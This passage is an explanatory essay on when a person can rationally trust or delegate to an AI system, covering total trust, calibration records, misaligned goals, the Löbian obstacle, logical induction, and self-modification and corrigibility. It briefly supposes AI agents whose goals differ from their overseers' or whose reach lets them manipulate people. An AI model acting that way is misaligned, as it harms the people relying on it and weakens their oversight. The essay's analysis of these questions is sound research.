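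A common reply is to include misreadings among the possible states. The AI should then update on "the figures look to me as if they clash", which is true even if it misread them. If both agents accept that each independently misreads figures 1% of the time, one report of a clash and one report of a match cancel out, and both agents return to the 20% prior.

This reply makes the common prior a stronger assumption, because the prior must now also cover how reliable each agent is. Suppose the AI and the reviewer each believe that they misread 1% of figures themselves and that the other misreads 10%. After hearing both readings, the AI would put the chance of an error at about 60%, and the reviewer would put it at 12%. Discussing this document further would not bring their estimates closer, but they could check old documents and count how often each of them had misread a figure.

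## When is it better to let another agent decide?

Suppose the reviewer and the AI count their past mistakes and find that the AI misreads far fewer figures than she does. She could then stop comparing probabilities with it and let it approve or return documents itself. She only has to expect its decisions to be at least as good as her own on the whole, even if she expects to disagree with some of them.

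If a person follows reflection and the AI shares her goals, she should be willing to let it make any decision for her. But nobody can follow reflection for an expert that doubts its own expertise. Total trust is a weaker rule that allows for such doubts and still justifies delegation.

### Experts who doubt their own expertise

Suppose two AI systems examine a document and tell each other their conclusions. System A is 90% sure that the document has an error, and System B is 80% sure that it doesn't. Here, "the expert" means whichever system is closer to the truth about this document. A is the expert if there is an error and B is the expert if there is none, so A is only 90% sure of being the expert.

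Now consider what the reviewer should believe on the supposition that A is the expert:

1. The rules of probability require P(A is the expert | A is the expert) = 1.
2. A's own credence that it is the expert is 0.9.
3. Reflection requires her to adopt A's credences on this supposition, so P(A is the expert | A is the expert) = 0.9.

Lines 1 and 3 contradict each other, and the same happens with any expert that isn't certain that it is the expert. In everyday cases from *Deference Done Better*, the best-informed person may not know that she is the best informed, and evidence can support a claim without making it certain that the evidence supports it. The earlier proof of reflection from a common prior avoided this problem by assuming that the AI knew exactly what it had found and what followed from it.

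In *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle* (2013), Elga defends a repaired rule called New Reflection, which is similar to earlier proposals by the philosophers Ned Hall and David Lewis. Under this rule, the reviewer adopts the credences that the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. If A learned that it was the expert, it would become certain of an error, so the reviewer should be certain of it too, and the contradiction no longer arises.

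But New Reflection also permits deference to a source that is always misleading. One such source is the "anti-expert", defined as whichever system is further from the truth. If the document has an error, the anti-expert is B. If B learned that it was the anti-expert, it would become certain of an error, and so would the reviewer if she learned the same thing. She therefore satisfies New Reflection towards the anti-expert, even though it would lose every even-money bet on whether the document has an error. *Deference Done Better* uses a similar example to argue that New Reflection is too weak. The rule concerns what an expert would believe after a correction, but an expert who makes decisions acts on the credences it already has.

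### Total trust

The reviewer totally trusts an expert if, for every quantity X and every number t,

Exp(X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t

where Exp is her own expected value. X could be the number of days that repairs will take. For a claim, X is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and the estimate is simply a probability. On learning that the expert is at least 90% sure of an error, she must become at least 90% sure herself. The rule also implies its mirror image: if the expert's estimate is at most t, hers must be too.

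Suppose that, in the example with systems A and B, she starts out 50% sure there is an error. The expert gives an error a probability of 90% if there is one and 20% if there isn't. If she learns that the expert is at least 90% sure of an error, she becomes certain there is one, which total trust allows but reflection doesn't. The table shows what happens if she lets the expert decide whether to return the document. The threshold is the lowest probability of an error at which returning the document is worthwhile.

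| Threshold | Reviewer, going by her 50% | The expert |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | Returns it | Returns it |
| 20% to 50% | Returns it | Returns it only if it has an error |
| 50% to 90% | Approves it | Returns it only if it has an error |
| Above 90% | Approves it | Approves it |

The expert never does worse than she would, and for thresholds between 20% and 90% it makes no mistakes. In practice, nobody could let "whichever system is closer to the truth" decide without knowing which one that was. But the table also describes a single, overly cautious AI that reports 90% for every faulty document and 20% for every sound one.

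### Why total trust justifies delegation

Dorst, Levinstein, Salow, Husic and Fitelson prove in *Deference Done Better* that one agent totally trusts another if and only if she would let the other make any decision for her instead of deciding on her present opinions. The result assumes that the two agents share their goals and that there are finitely many possible worlds.

The proof is short when the only options are acting and not acting. Let X be how much better off she would be if she acted. The expert acts when its estimate of X is at least 0. By total trust, her estimate of X in those cases is also at least 0, so she expects acting to be the right choice. In all other cases, by the mirror-image rule, she expects not acting to be the right choice. Letting the expert decide is therefore at least as good, by her estimate, as always acting or never acting, her only alternatives if she doesn't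 know its opinion.

Conversely, suppose total trust fails for some X and t, meaning she would estimate X at less than t if she learned that the expert estimates it at t or more. Someone could then offer the expert a choice between X and a fixed payment just below t. The expert would choose X in exactly the cases where she expects the payment to be worth more.

A reviewer can trust an expert about every individual claim and still expect to lose by letting the expert decide. Suppose a document may be sound, have a minor error or have a serious one, and the reviewer gives these possibilities 17%, 56% and 27%. The expert gives them 45%, 10% and 45% if the document is sound, 15%, 70% and 15% if the error is minor, and 30%, 10% and 60% if it is serious. The reviewer then passes every test of trust about a single claim, even for probabilities that are conditional on other claims. Now suppose a gamble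 pays $29 if the document is sound, loses $3 if it has a minor error and loses $13 if it has a serious one. The expert would accept the gamble in all three cases, but the reviewer expects it to lose 26 cents on average. Total trust rules this out because it also covers quantities such as the gamble's payoff.

The theory also gives a test for whether a self-doubting expert can deserve total trust. Each possible expert's credences must be a mixture of what it would believe if it learned that it was the expert and what the other possible experts believe. A's 90% passes because it lies between B's 20% and the 100% A would reach after learning this. The anti-expert fails because B's 20% is below both A's 90% and the 100% B would reach.

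The listener's credence must also lie within the experts' range. A reviewer who started at 95% could not totally trust even the first expert. If the threshold for returning the document were 92%, she would return it, while the expert would approve it whatever the truth was.

*Deference Done Better* proves that nobody can guarantee a loss to a person who totally trusts her later opinions, as long as the bets offered don't depend on what she comes to believe. So if she may later doubt her own judgment, van Fraassen's original betting argument, which relies on the threat of a sure loss, supports total trust but not reflection.

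### Expecting the expert to be more accurate

People who let an expert decide would usually say they expect it to be more accurate than they are. This explanation is correct only if it holds for many ways of measuring accuracy. A measure is proper if every agent expects its own estimate to score better than any other particular estimate. The 2021 paper proves that an agent totally trusts an expert exactly when it expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as its own on every proper measure.

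Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, gives a more direct proof that measures accuracy using gambles. An agent makes an error if it would accept a gamble that turns out to lose, or reject one that turns out to win. Its inaccuracy is the total amount at stake in these errors, with some gambles weighted more than others. An agent that is more accurate under every weighting therefore makes better decisions whatever gambles it faces.

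A better score on one measure doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the reviewer is 20% sure that a document contains an error, and the AI is 100% sure when there is one and 40% sure when there isn't. She expects the AI's squared error to average 0.128, compared with 0.16 for her own estimate. But if the threshold for returning a document is 30%, the AI will return every document, including the 80% she expects to be sound. She would do better to approve them all. *Deference Done Better* gives a more complex version of this example. An AI that beats people on a benchmark with a single scoring rule may still make worse decisions than they would.

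### Trusting an agent on one subject

Hardly anyone should be trusted to make all of another person's decisions. We might let a weather forecaster decide whether we take an umbrella, but not whether we change jobs. This is local trust, which is total trust restricted to one subject.

The post *Local Trust* gives the example of a forecaster, Alice, who only reports a 100%, 75%, 25% or 0% chance of rain. The table applies her frequencies to 300 days.

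| Alice's forecast | Days | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20 (100%) |
| 75% | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| 25% | 120 | 30 (25%) |
| 0% | 60 | 0 (0%) |
| All | 300 | 120 (40%) |

Someone who knows these frequencies but hasn't heard today's forecast should be 40% sure of rain. If they learn that Alice is at least 75% sure, they should be 75% sure, because it rained on 90 of those 120 days. The condition also holds at the other thresholds, so they totally trust Alice about rain. But if they learn that Alice's forecast is exactly 75%, they should be only 70% sure. Alice is overconfident when she says 75%, but the days when she is at least 75% sure also include her 100% forecasts, which were always right.

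Consider a daily bet that wins $28 if it rains and loses $72 if it doesn't, which is worth taking only above 72%. Over the 300 days, the three ways of deciding give different results:

- Going by the 40% prior, she never bets and ends up with $0.
- If she lets Alice decide, Alice bets on all 120 days with a forecast of 75% or 100%, and wins $360.
- If she hears the forecast first and treats 75% as 70%, she bets only on the 20 days when Alice is certain, and wins $560.

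So she should prefer Alice's forecasts to her own prior, but she does even better by correcting them. The correction helps only while Alice's record stays the same. Lange similarly argues that users should keep assessing an AI system's reliability instead of assuming it.

According to a reply to a comment on the post, the listener in this example knows more about Alice's calibration than Alice does, because Alice is an expert on rain but not on the quality of her own opinions. This is also why the trust is only local. When Alice's forecast is 75%, she gives the claim "Alice's forecast is 75% and it will rain" a probability of 75%, but the listener gives it only 70%. The listener should therefore not let Alice decide bets that depend on her own forecasts as well as on the weather. An expert who has no doubts about her own expertise can earn total trust on every subject only if reflection holds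 for her too.

The argument about two options shows that local trust is enough to justify letting the expert decide on any bet on a yes-or-no question. *Deference Done Better* only conjectures that this holds for questions in general.

Even local trust can fail when the reviewer has evidence of her own. In the first section's table, she is 10% sure of an error in a document that reads smoothly. The AI will be either 99% or 11% sure, but the true error rates among such documents are 95% and 8% respectively. On learning that the AI was at least 99% sure, she would be only 95% sure, so she doesn't totally trust it about errors. But letting the AI decide would be worse than relying on her reading alone only if the threshold lay between 10% and 11% or between 95% and 99%.

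### When the AI has different goals

So far, we have assumed that both agents want the same things. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. It points out that people often delegate to someone whose goals differ from theirs, such as a financial adviser who charges fees the client would rather not pay.

They first ask when the reviewer should let an AI make every decision. They assume that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and goals, and that any two acts can be combined into a conditional one, such as "return the document if it is long and approve it otherwise". They prove that she should delegate every decision only if the two would rank acts the same way once she knew what the AI believed and wanted. Whenever she would then strictly prefer one act to another, the AI must strictly prefer it too.

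To see why, suppose that she and the AI would disagree about which of two acts is better if the AI had certain beliefs and goals. Someone could set up a choice between those acts that takes effect only if the AI has those beliefs and goals. Otherwise, the outcome is the same whichever act the AI chooses. The AI would choose the act that is worse by her standards in the only case where the choice matters.

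Delegating one kind of decision is much less demanding. For the 8,000 documents that read smoothly, the table shows the total days lost to delays and repairs, depending on who decides and how long it takes to repair the damage from a missed error. It again assumes that returning a document takes one day.

| Who decides | 5 days of repairs per missed error | 20 days of repairs per missed error |
|---|---|---|
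| The reviewer, going by her 10% | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| An AI with her goals | 3,400 | 8,000 |
| An AI that counts a day of delay as four days | 3,400 | 13,120 |
| An AI that counts a day of delay as half a day | 8,000 | 8,000 |

When an error takes five days to repair, the AI that greatly exaggerates how much harm delays do is as useful to the reviewer as an AI that shares her goals. It returns a document only if it is at least 80% sure of an error, whereas she would need to be only 20% sure, but its credence is always 99% or 11%, so both thresholds lead to the same decisions. The AI that cares too little about delays returns everything and doubles her losses. When repairs take 20 days, the AI that exaggerates the harm of delays is the harmful one, because it approves documents that she would have returned. The reviewer therefore needs to know in which direction the AI's goals differ from hers,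 and which decisions it will face.

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment. Their theorem gives the condition for never expecting to lose by delegating, but it doesn't measure how much she would lose from a small difference in goals. If an error takes five days to repair, an AI that counted a day of delay as 1.01 days would depart from her wishes only when it put the chance of an error between 20% and 20.2%. If its probabilities were right, she would lose, on average, at most about a hundredth of a day on each such decision. She might accept that for routine documents, but if nothing limits the stakes, even a slight difference in goals can lead to large losses.

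### Reach

Delegation can also change which decisions there are to make. Herrmann and colleagues use "reach" for the acts available to an agent and the kinds of problem it can take on. An AI might be able to negotiate thousands of contracts at once, or manipulate people in ways its overseer could not.

In their example, a person and an agent have the same beliefs and goals, and each must decide whether to open boxes that may contain gains or losses. The person can open any of three boxes. One is worth 2 on average, one is worth 0, and one has a negative average value, so she leaves it closed. The agent can open the same three and two more, worth 2.5 and 5 on average. If each faces one of its own boxes at random, the person gains 0.67 on average and the agent gains 1.9. She should therefore let the agent choose for her if its fee is less than 1.23 per box.

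In principle, greater reach can outweigh any misalignment. Even an agent that tries to give her the worst result it can is worth using if its worst option is better for her than the best she could do alone. But greater reach can also make an agent with good judgment too dangerous to use, if that reach leads to situations worse than any she would have faced alone.

The paper's score for comparing agents with different reach counts missed gains as losses, so it can favour the wrong agent. Suppose the reviewer would face a box that always pays 1. The agent would be equally likely to face a box that always pays 4 or a risky box that is equally likely to pay 8 or lose 10. It would rightly leave the risky box closed, so its expected payoff is 2, twice hers. But the score penalizes it for the 8 it might have won, so she scores higher. If she wants the highest expected payoff, she should compare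 the expected payoffs directly.

### Do both parties have to maximize expected utility?

These results assume that the reviewer and the AI both maximize expected utility, so each chooses the act with the best average outcome according to its own beliefs and goals. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that this rarely holds in practice, and that AI systems may have inconsistent preferences or behave differently in different contexts. They defend the assumption as a standard for rational delegation, and argue that if delegating everything is hard to justify even for transparent, rational agents, it will be harder still for opaque ones.

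The second argument holds up well. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Unless the reviewer is indifferent among all three, the AI will choose wrongly for her in at least one pair, so she shouldn't let it make every decision. An AI with inconsistent preferences is therefore not an exception to the theorem.

The assumption matters more for the reviewer, because total trust doesn't justify delegation if she judges every option by its worst possible outcome. Suppose Alice offers to decide for her on a daily bet that wins or loses $10 depending on whether it rains. Alice would bet on 120 of the 300 days, win on 90 and lose on 30, for a total gain of $600. The reviewer totally trusts Alice about rain, but she would still refuse the offer, because she can be sure of losing nothing by never betting.

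To delegate one kind of decision, the reviewer only needs to know what the AI would choose in the cases likely to come up and how those choices would turn out for her. The AI doesn't have to maximize anything. As with any track record, she can rely on this knowledge only if the AI keeps behaving as it did before.

Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that the reviewer could learn from experience by sometimes deciding herself, sometimes delegating, and comparing the results. In their simulations, a standard learning algorithm settled on the better choice when the payoffs did not vary much. They note that this method becomes less useful as the stakes rise. The reviewer could use it to find out whether the AI should return routine documents, since each mistake loses only a few days, but not for a decision where a single mistake would be catastrophic.

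## Can a limited reasoner trust one whose reasoning it cannot reproduce?

The results so far assume that both agents know every logical consequence of what they know. In an earlier example, the AI found 600 documents whose totals did not add up. A perfect Bayesian who had read one of these documents would already know its total was wrong, because the figures on the page determine the correct total. She would have no reason to rely on the AI for arithmetic.

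*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies it. Under the rules of probability, a claim is at least as probable as any claim that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real reviewers have to calculate, and they rely on an AI partly because it can calculate further than they can.

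### Trust without predicting every step

A weak chess player can be confident that a grandmaster will beat her, even if she doesn't know any of the grandmaster's moves in advance. If she could predict every move, she would play as well as the grandmaster.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff proposed that a theory of trust must allow for the possibility that the trusting agent cannot predict what the trusted agent will do. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) call this requirement the Vingean Principle in *Understanding Trust*. When an agent cannot predict another's actions, its trust has to depend on general properties of the other agent, such as its goals and how it makes decisions.

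*Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024) discusses reflective oracles, imaginary devices that let an agent look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. They allow Bayesian agents to reason about each other without contradiction. But an agent with such a device can foresee everything the other will do, so reflective oracles don't show how an agent could trust another without that foresight.

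### Why an agent that needs proof cannot trust its equal

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that reason by logic. Suppose an AI takes an action only after proving in a formal system T that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that also requires a proof in T before acting but has more computing power. The successor will find proofs that the first AI has not found, so the first AI cannot check them one by one. It needs a general principle that any action provably safe in T is safe.

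Löb's theorem prevents T from proving this principle. For any statement S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T also proves S itself. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself:

L: if T proves L, then S.

1. Suppose T proves L. T can verify its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves L. Combining this with L gives S, so T proves S.
2. T can go through step 1 itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves S".
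3. Now suppose T also proves "if T proves S, then S". Together with step 2, this gives "if T proves L, then S". That is L, so T proves L.
4. By step 1, T proves S.

If S is "0 = 1", a system that proved its own proofs of S correct would also prove that 0 = 1. If S is "this action is safe", the AI can prove that a proof of S would be correct only when T already proves S. It therefore cannot approve all the successor's future actions in advance, even though it would accept each of the successor's proofs if it found them itself. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. The AI could approve a successor that used a weaker system, if T can prove that system reliable, but each generation could then prove less than the one before.

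Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The argument fails when "proves" is replaced with "is at least 99% sure of". In step 1, the agent might be 99% sure of L and 99% sure that it is 99% sure of L. Unlike proofs, these beliefs can lose certainty when combined, so the agent may be only 98% sure of S. The argument stops there, because even if the agent trusts all its opinions held at 99%, that trust doesn't cover an opinion held at 98%.

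Armstrong's observation removes an obstacle, but as Demski and colleagues note, he did not prove that probabilistic agents would trust their successors. Such a proof needs an account of how a limited agent can assign sensible probabilities to statements about logic and about itself.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016. A logical inductor gives every logical sentence a probability and revises it each day, while a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proven sentences. We treat each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The inductor must set its prices so that no trading strategy a computer can run reasonably fast could make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. For example, if it kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for larger and larger n, a trader could profit by always selling.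 The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, unless there is a fast way to predict the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm meeting this condition exists.

A logical inductor can learto rely on claims that it cannot yet check. If a fast program produces an endless series of provable statements, the inductor's probability for the nth statement on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if a theorem prover would not reach that statement until much later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproven results after verifying enough earlier ones.

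This is the kind of trust the Vingean Principle requires, but the theorem covers only claims that can be produced quickly, even if they are slow to prove. An AI might use an enormous amount of computation to produce a single claim. The theorem also doesn't give a useful limit on how many claims the inductor must see before it trusts the rest.

### Trusting one's later self

An inductor's later self has thought for longer and seen more proofs, so the present self cannot reproduce its reasoning. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the present self's probability for a claim is about equal to the average probability it expects to have later. This isn't enough for trust, because it can hold even when the later self is certain to be wrong. Suppose the present self is 50% sure of a claim, and is certain that its later self will be sure the claim is true if it is false, and sure the claim is false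 if it is true. The average probability it expects to have later is still 50%.

Their self-trust theorem is stronger. Roughly, supposing that its later self gives a claim a probability above p, the present self gives the claim a probability of at least about p. This resembles total trust, applied to oneself.

The theorem needs the word "about" because some sentences refer to the inductor's own future probabilities. Let X be the sentence "tomorrow I will give X a probability below 90%". If tomorrow's probability turns out to be above 90%, X is false, so the inductor should give X a probability of 0 on that supposition. An exact version of the theorem would require at least 90%. Garrabrant and colleagues call the exact version "false and undesirable". Someone who knows exactly what the later self will think can sometimes do better than the later self, as the listener in the previous section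 did with Alice's forecasts.

Everyday predictions can have the same effect. If engineers repair a machine whenever an AI puts the chance of a breakdown above 90%, anyone who learns that the AI has made such a prediction should expect the engineers to repair the machine and prevent the breakdown.

The inductor's probability for X approaches 90%. If it were confident that X was true, its probability would be above 90%, making X false. If it were confident that X was false, its probability would be below 90%, making X true. The probability ends up so close to 90% that the inductor can't predict which side it will be on, and assigns about a 90% chance to its being below.

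The theorem deals with such sentences by blurring the threshold. Instead of asking whether the later probability is above 90%, it gives that probability a weight, which could be 0 up to 90% and then rise steadily to 1 at 91%. It guarantees that

average of (weight × truth) ≥ 90% × average weight

apart from an error that shrinks to zero over time. Truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and the averages are the inductor's present expectations.

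Suppose tomorrow's probability for X will be 89.999% or 90.001%, with a 10% chance of the higher figure.

| Threshold | Weight given to 90.001% | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Blurred from 90% to 91% | 0.001 | 0 | 0.00009 |

The left side is 0 in both rows because X is false whenever the weight is positive. The inequality fails by 9 percentage points with an exact threshold, but by less than 0.01 percentage points with a blurred one, which is within the error term. Blurring makes no difference to a claim to which the later self will assign 95% probability, because the weight is 1 either way.

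Rounding to whole percentages does not blur the threshold in this way, because the AI's report still switches from 89% to 90% at an exact point. A sentence about the rounded report would therefore cause the same trouble as X.

These results describe long-run behavior. Garrabrant and colleagues say their bounds on how quickly this behavior emerges are poor and their algorithm uses resources inefficiently. The theorem also provides little information about later opinions the inductor expects almost never to hold, because both sides of the inequality are then close to zero.

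### Trust as having no wish to change the other

Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if, given the chance to modify it, the first agent would not prefer to do so. Trust in this sense depends on which modifications are possible, and it can require more than a willingness to delegate. In the previous section, the reviewer was willing to let an overly cautious AI decide, even though it gave every sound document a 20% chance of an error, but she would still have preferred to change that 20% to 0%.

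A person who trusts an AI in this sense has no reason to wish its developers had built it differently. An AI that trusts people in this sense will not interfere when they decide to alter it or shut it down, which is a central part of what AI safety researchers call corrigibility.

Demski and colleagues begin with agents that can modify themselves. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them. Many decision theories do not tile. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. But an ordinary agent that sees heads will refuse, since paying then only loses money, so before the toss it would want to change its later self. Wei Dai's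 updateless decision theory avoids this by choosing the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance.

Demski and colleagues prove that agents of this kind never strictly prefer to modify themselves, under three different sets of assumptions.

- **Choosing a complete plan at once.** The agent decides in advance how to respond to everything it might observe. The theorem assumes that outcomes depend only on what the agent does, and not on how it comes to do it. For any plan that includes self-modification, some other plan produces the same behaviour without it and is therefore equally good. But the agent has worked out all its future actions, so it never has to trust anything it cannot predict.
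- **Choosing each response separately.** Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a button twice, with its memory erased in between, and gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is less than a one-third chance that its other choice is green, it will press red. The theorem assumes that there are no such traps, which comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good by its own lights.
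- **Knowing only how it will choose.** The agent knows that it will take whichever action has the highest expected value, but not which action that will be. This satisfies the Vingean Principle. However, each self-modification may change only one response and may not force another self-modification. The agent must also value its future choice at least as highly as it would if it knew what the choice was.

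The last assumption is demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and say that it almost violates the Vingean Principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience* (2026) relaxes it by letting the estimate fall short by a small amount ε. Self-modification can then look better than the alternatives by at most ε. The paper also argues that this amount averages out to zero as the agent learns, although the argument needs several further assumptions.

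Demski (2026), in *Understanding Trust Project Update*, describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, that treats self-modification more realistically. In the original theorems, only a special class of actions changes the agent, and those actions always work. In the follow-up, any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning, which Demski calls an incremental improvement.

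### Trusting a different reasoner

A reviewer knows much less about an AI than an agent knows about its later self, since the agent knows what procedure its later self will use. On a project page for MATS, Demski proposes modelling human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and asks when the first should trust the second, which is still an open question.

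The trading argument suggests a partial answer. Suppose people eventually check the AI's claims and nearly always find them true. A trader who bought shares in each new claim would then profit until the human inductor raised its prices to match, so it would learn to follow the AI. But this argument doesn't cover claims that nobody ever checks.

Demski has also proposed a more general relation between agents, called endorsement. Alice endorses Bob's beliefs about a subject if her own credences satisfy reflection towards his. Demski uses this to describe how Alice might see Bob, not how she should. Alice can also endorse Bob as pursuing a goal, which means that, to achieve that goal herself, she would copy whatever he chose. She can do this without knowing how he reached his choice. For Demski, endorsing Bob in this way is what it means to see him as an agent pursuing that goal. A commenter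 objected that a strong chess player would not copy a weaker player's moves but would still see the weaker player as an agent trying to win.

We can also use endorsement to compare experts. Alice trusts Carol more than Bob if she would copy Carol's choice even after learning Bob's, but would not copy Bob's after learning Carol's. Demski expected such comparisons to be transitive, but another commenter found a counterexample. Suppose two AIs judge whether a document has an error, and the first is right 75% of the time and the second 99%. A monitor reports only whether the second AI has made a mistake.

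- Given the monitor's report and the first AI's answer, the reviewer follows the first AI, because the monitor tells her nothing about the document.
- Given both AIs' answers, she follows the second AI.
- Given the monitor's report and the second AI's answer, she does the opposite of what the second AI says whenever the monitor reports a mistake.

So she ranks the first AI above the monitor and the second AI above the first, but she cannot simply follow the second AI once she has also heard from the monitor. We therefore cannot always rank experts by how much to trust them, because one expert's report may be about how reliable another is.

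### An honest speaker that the listener cannot model

A reviewer also has to consider how the AI decides what to tell her. If it shows her three errors, she learns both that the errors exist and that the AI chose to report them. To use the second fact, she needs some idea of what else it might have said. Demski argues in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that this can be impossible even if she is certain the AI is honest.

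1. Suppose the listener is certain that everything the AI says is true. She also keeps an open mind about how it chooses what to say, giving some positive probability to every program that might be generating its statements.
2. One such program lists all the theorems of arithmetic, one after another, forever. If the AI's statements keep matching this list, her probability that it is running this program can rise above 50%.
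3. Every theorem appears somewhere on the list. For any theorem, she must therefore be more than 50% sure that the AI will eventually state it.
4. Since she is certain that the AI is honest, she must also be more than 50% sure that each theorem is true, and less than 50% sure of its negation.
5. Her probabilities would then separate every provable statement of arithmetic from every disprovable one. No computer program can do this, so no program could calculate her probabilities.

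A listener whose beliefs can be computed must therefore give up one of these conditions. She might have inconsistent beliefs, doubt the AI's honesty, or refuse to consider some ways it might be choosing its statements.

Several commenters doubted that this result had much to do with honesty or filtered evidence. One argued that the difficulty comes from expecting the listener to work out now everything an endless process will produce. Nobody can have a perfect model of a speaker as complex as themselves, whether or not the speaker is honest. Another replied that the conditions cause trouble only together. The listener might have an exact model of the AI and still be unable to extract all its predictions, so it is unclear whether she "believes" them.

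Demski answered that the standard Bayesian idea of belief does not allow this distinction. If a hypothesis implies a statement, a Bayesian who accepts the hypothesis must accept the statement immediately, even if working it out would take a billion years. But Demski agreed that the result was mainly a problem for orthodox Bayesians and was better presented as a limit on how rich a learner's hypotheses can be.

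The commenters are right that step 3 is the demanding one, because it requires the listener to know all the consequences of a hypothesis as soon as she accepts it. A logical inductor doesn't have to meet this requirement, since its beliefs become fully consistent only in the limit. It could be 60% sure that the AI is listing the theorems of arithmetic but only 40% sure of some very long theorem, because it has not yet worked out that the theorem is on the list.

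## What does a good calibration record say about the next prediction?

A reviewer who cannot follow an AI's reasoning can still count how often its past reports were right. If 99% of the reports it made with 99% confidence were correct, it is calibrated at that level. But this figure is an average over everything the AI has flagged, and she has to decide about a single document, on which the AI may be more or less reliable than its average.

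### An average can hide a group that is often wrong

Suppose an AI has flagged 10,000 documents as 99% likely to contain an error, and 200 of them are translations.

| | Flags at 99% | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 9,800 | 9,780 (99.8%) |
| Translations | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,900 (99%) |

The AI is perfectly calibrated at 99%, but anyone who notices that a flagged document is a translation should be only 60% sure that it has an error.

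Sánchez found a similar pattern after giving AI models three attempts at each of 41 questions about a folder of financial documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, averaging 98.5%. It was always right on questions meant to need two linked look-ups, but only 67% of the time on those meant to need five. A user who can see that a question is complicated should therefore trust the same stated confidence less than on a simple one.

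Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A test with the right mix of hard and easy tasks could make such a model look perfectly calibrated.

A stronger requirement, called multicalibration, is that the AI must be calibrated within every group on a chosen list. For each group S and each reported probability x,

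P(H | the AI reports x and the case is in S) = x

The groups may overlap. If translations were on the list, the AI would have to report 60% for those 200 documents. Conversation calibration, discussed in the section on agreement, applies the same idea to groups defined by what the other party just said.

Someone still has to choose the groups, and they can't divide the cases too finely. If every document were its own group, the AI would be calibrated only if it reported 0% or 100% each time and was never wrong. So a reviewer may always notice something about a document that nobody used to define a group.

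### How many trials does it take to support 99%?

If an AI is wrong about a share p of its flags, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that n flags in a row are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, this chance falls below 5% at 299 flags, and for higher error rates it is even lower. About 300 flags without a mistake therefore support the claim that at most 1% are wrong, at the usual 95% confidence level.

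| Claim | Flags needed with no mistakes | With one mistake | With two mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% wrong | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| At most 0.1% wrong | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| At most one in a million wrong | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

To pass, an AI usually needs an error rate well below the one claimed. An AI that is wrong 1% of the time has a 5% chance of getting through 299 flags without a mistake, compared with 74% for one that is wrong 0.1% of the time.

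The probability that the next flag is right is different from the 95%, and to calculate it the reviewer also needs a prior. If she began by treating every error rate as equally likely, after 300 correct flags she should put the chance that the next one is wrong at 1 in 302, or about 0.3%. If she began with more doubt about the AI, her estimate of that chance would be higher.

She needs this many cases for each group she cares about. Translations make up 2% of the flags in the example, so the AI would have to flag about 15,000 documents to give her 300 translations. Related cases also provide less evidence than independent ones. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, where an AI model solved nine open math problems, one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. The study provides even less evidence about very confident predictions, because the model gave only one problem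 a 90% chance or higher, and failed to solve it.

The reviewer must also be able to find out which flags were right. Sánchez used an automatic grader, then hand-checked 25 of the answers it had passed. All 25 were correct, but Sánchez notes that up to about 13% of the passed answers could still have been wrong. A grader whose error rate is that uncertain cannot show that an AI is right 99% of the time.

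### New kinds of cases

Even a large record describes only the kinds of cases it came from. If the flags the AI makes with 99% confidence for a new client are split equally between originals and translations, only 80% of them will be right, although the AI hasn't changed. Statisticians call this change in the mix of cases a distribution shift.

Multicalibration protects against some shifts. If the AI reported 99.8% for originals and 60% for translations, its reports would stay accurate however the mix of the two changed. They could still become inaccurate if the translations started coming from a different language, or if a kind of document not on the list appeared.

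A model can be well calibrated on one task and badly on another. GPT-5.6-sol's confidence closely matched its accuracy on the chart-reading quiz described in the first section. On the financial documents, its average confidence was slightly higher than on the quiz, but it was right only 82.9% of the time.

A new version of a model raises the same problem. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst of the 15 models they tested, below Google's older Gemini 2.5 models. If a developer replaces its model every few months, a reviewer may not have time to collect 3,000 checked flags from any one version.

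### Predictions that change what they predict

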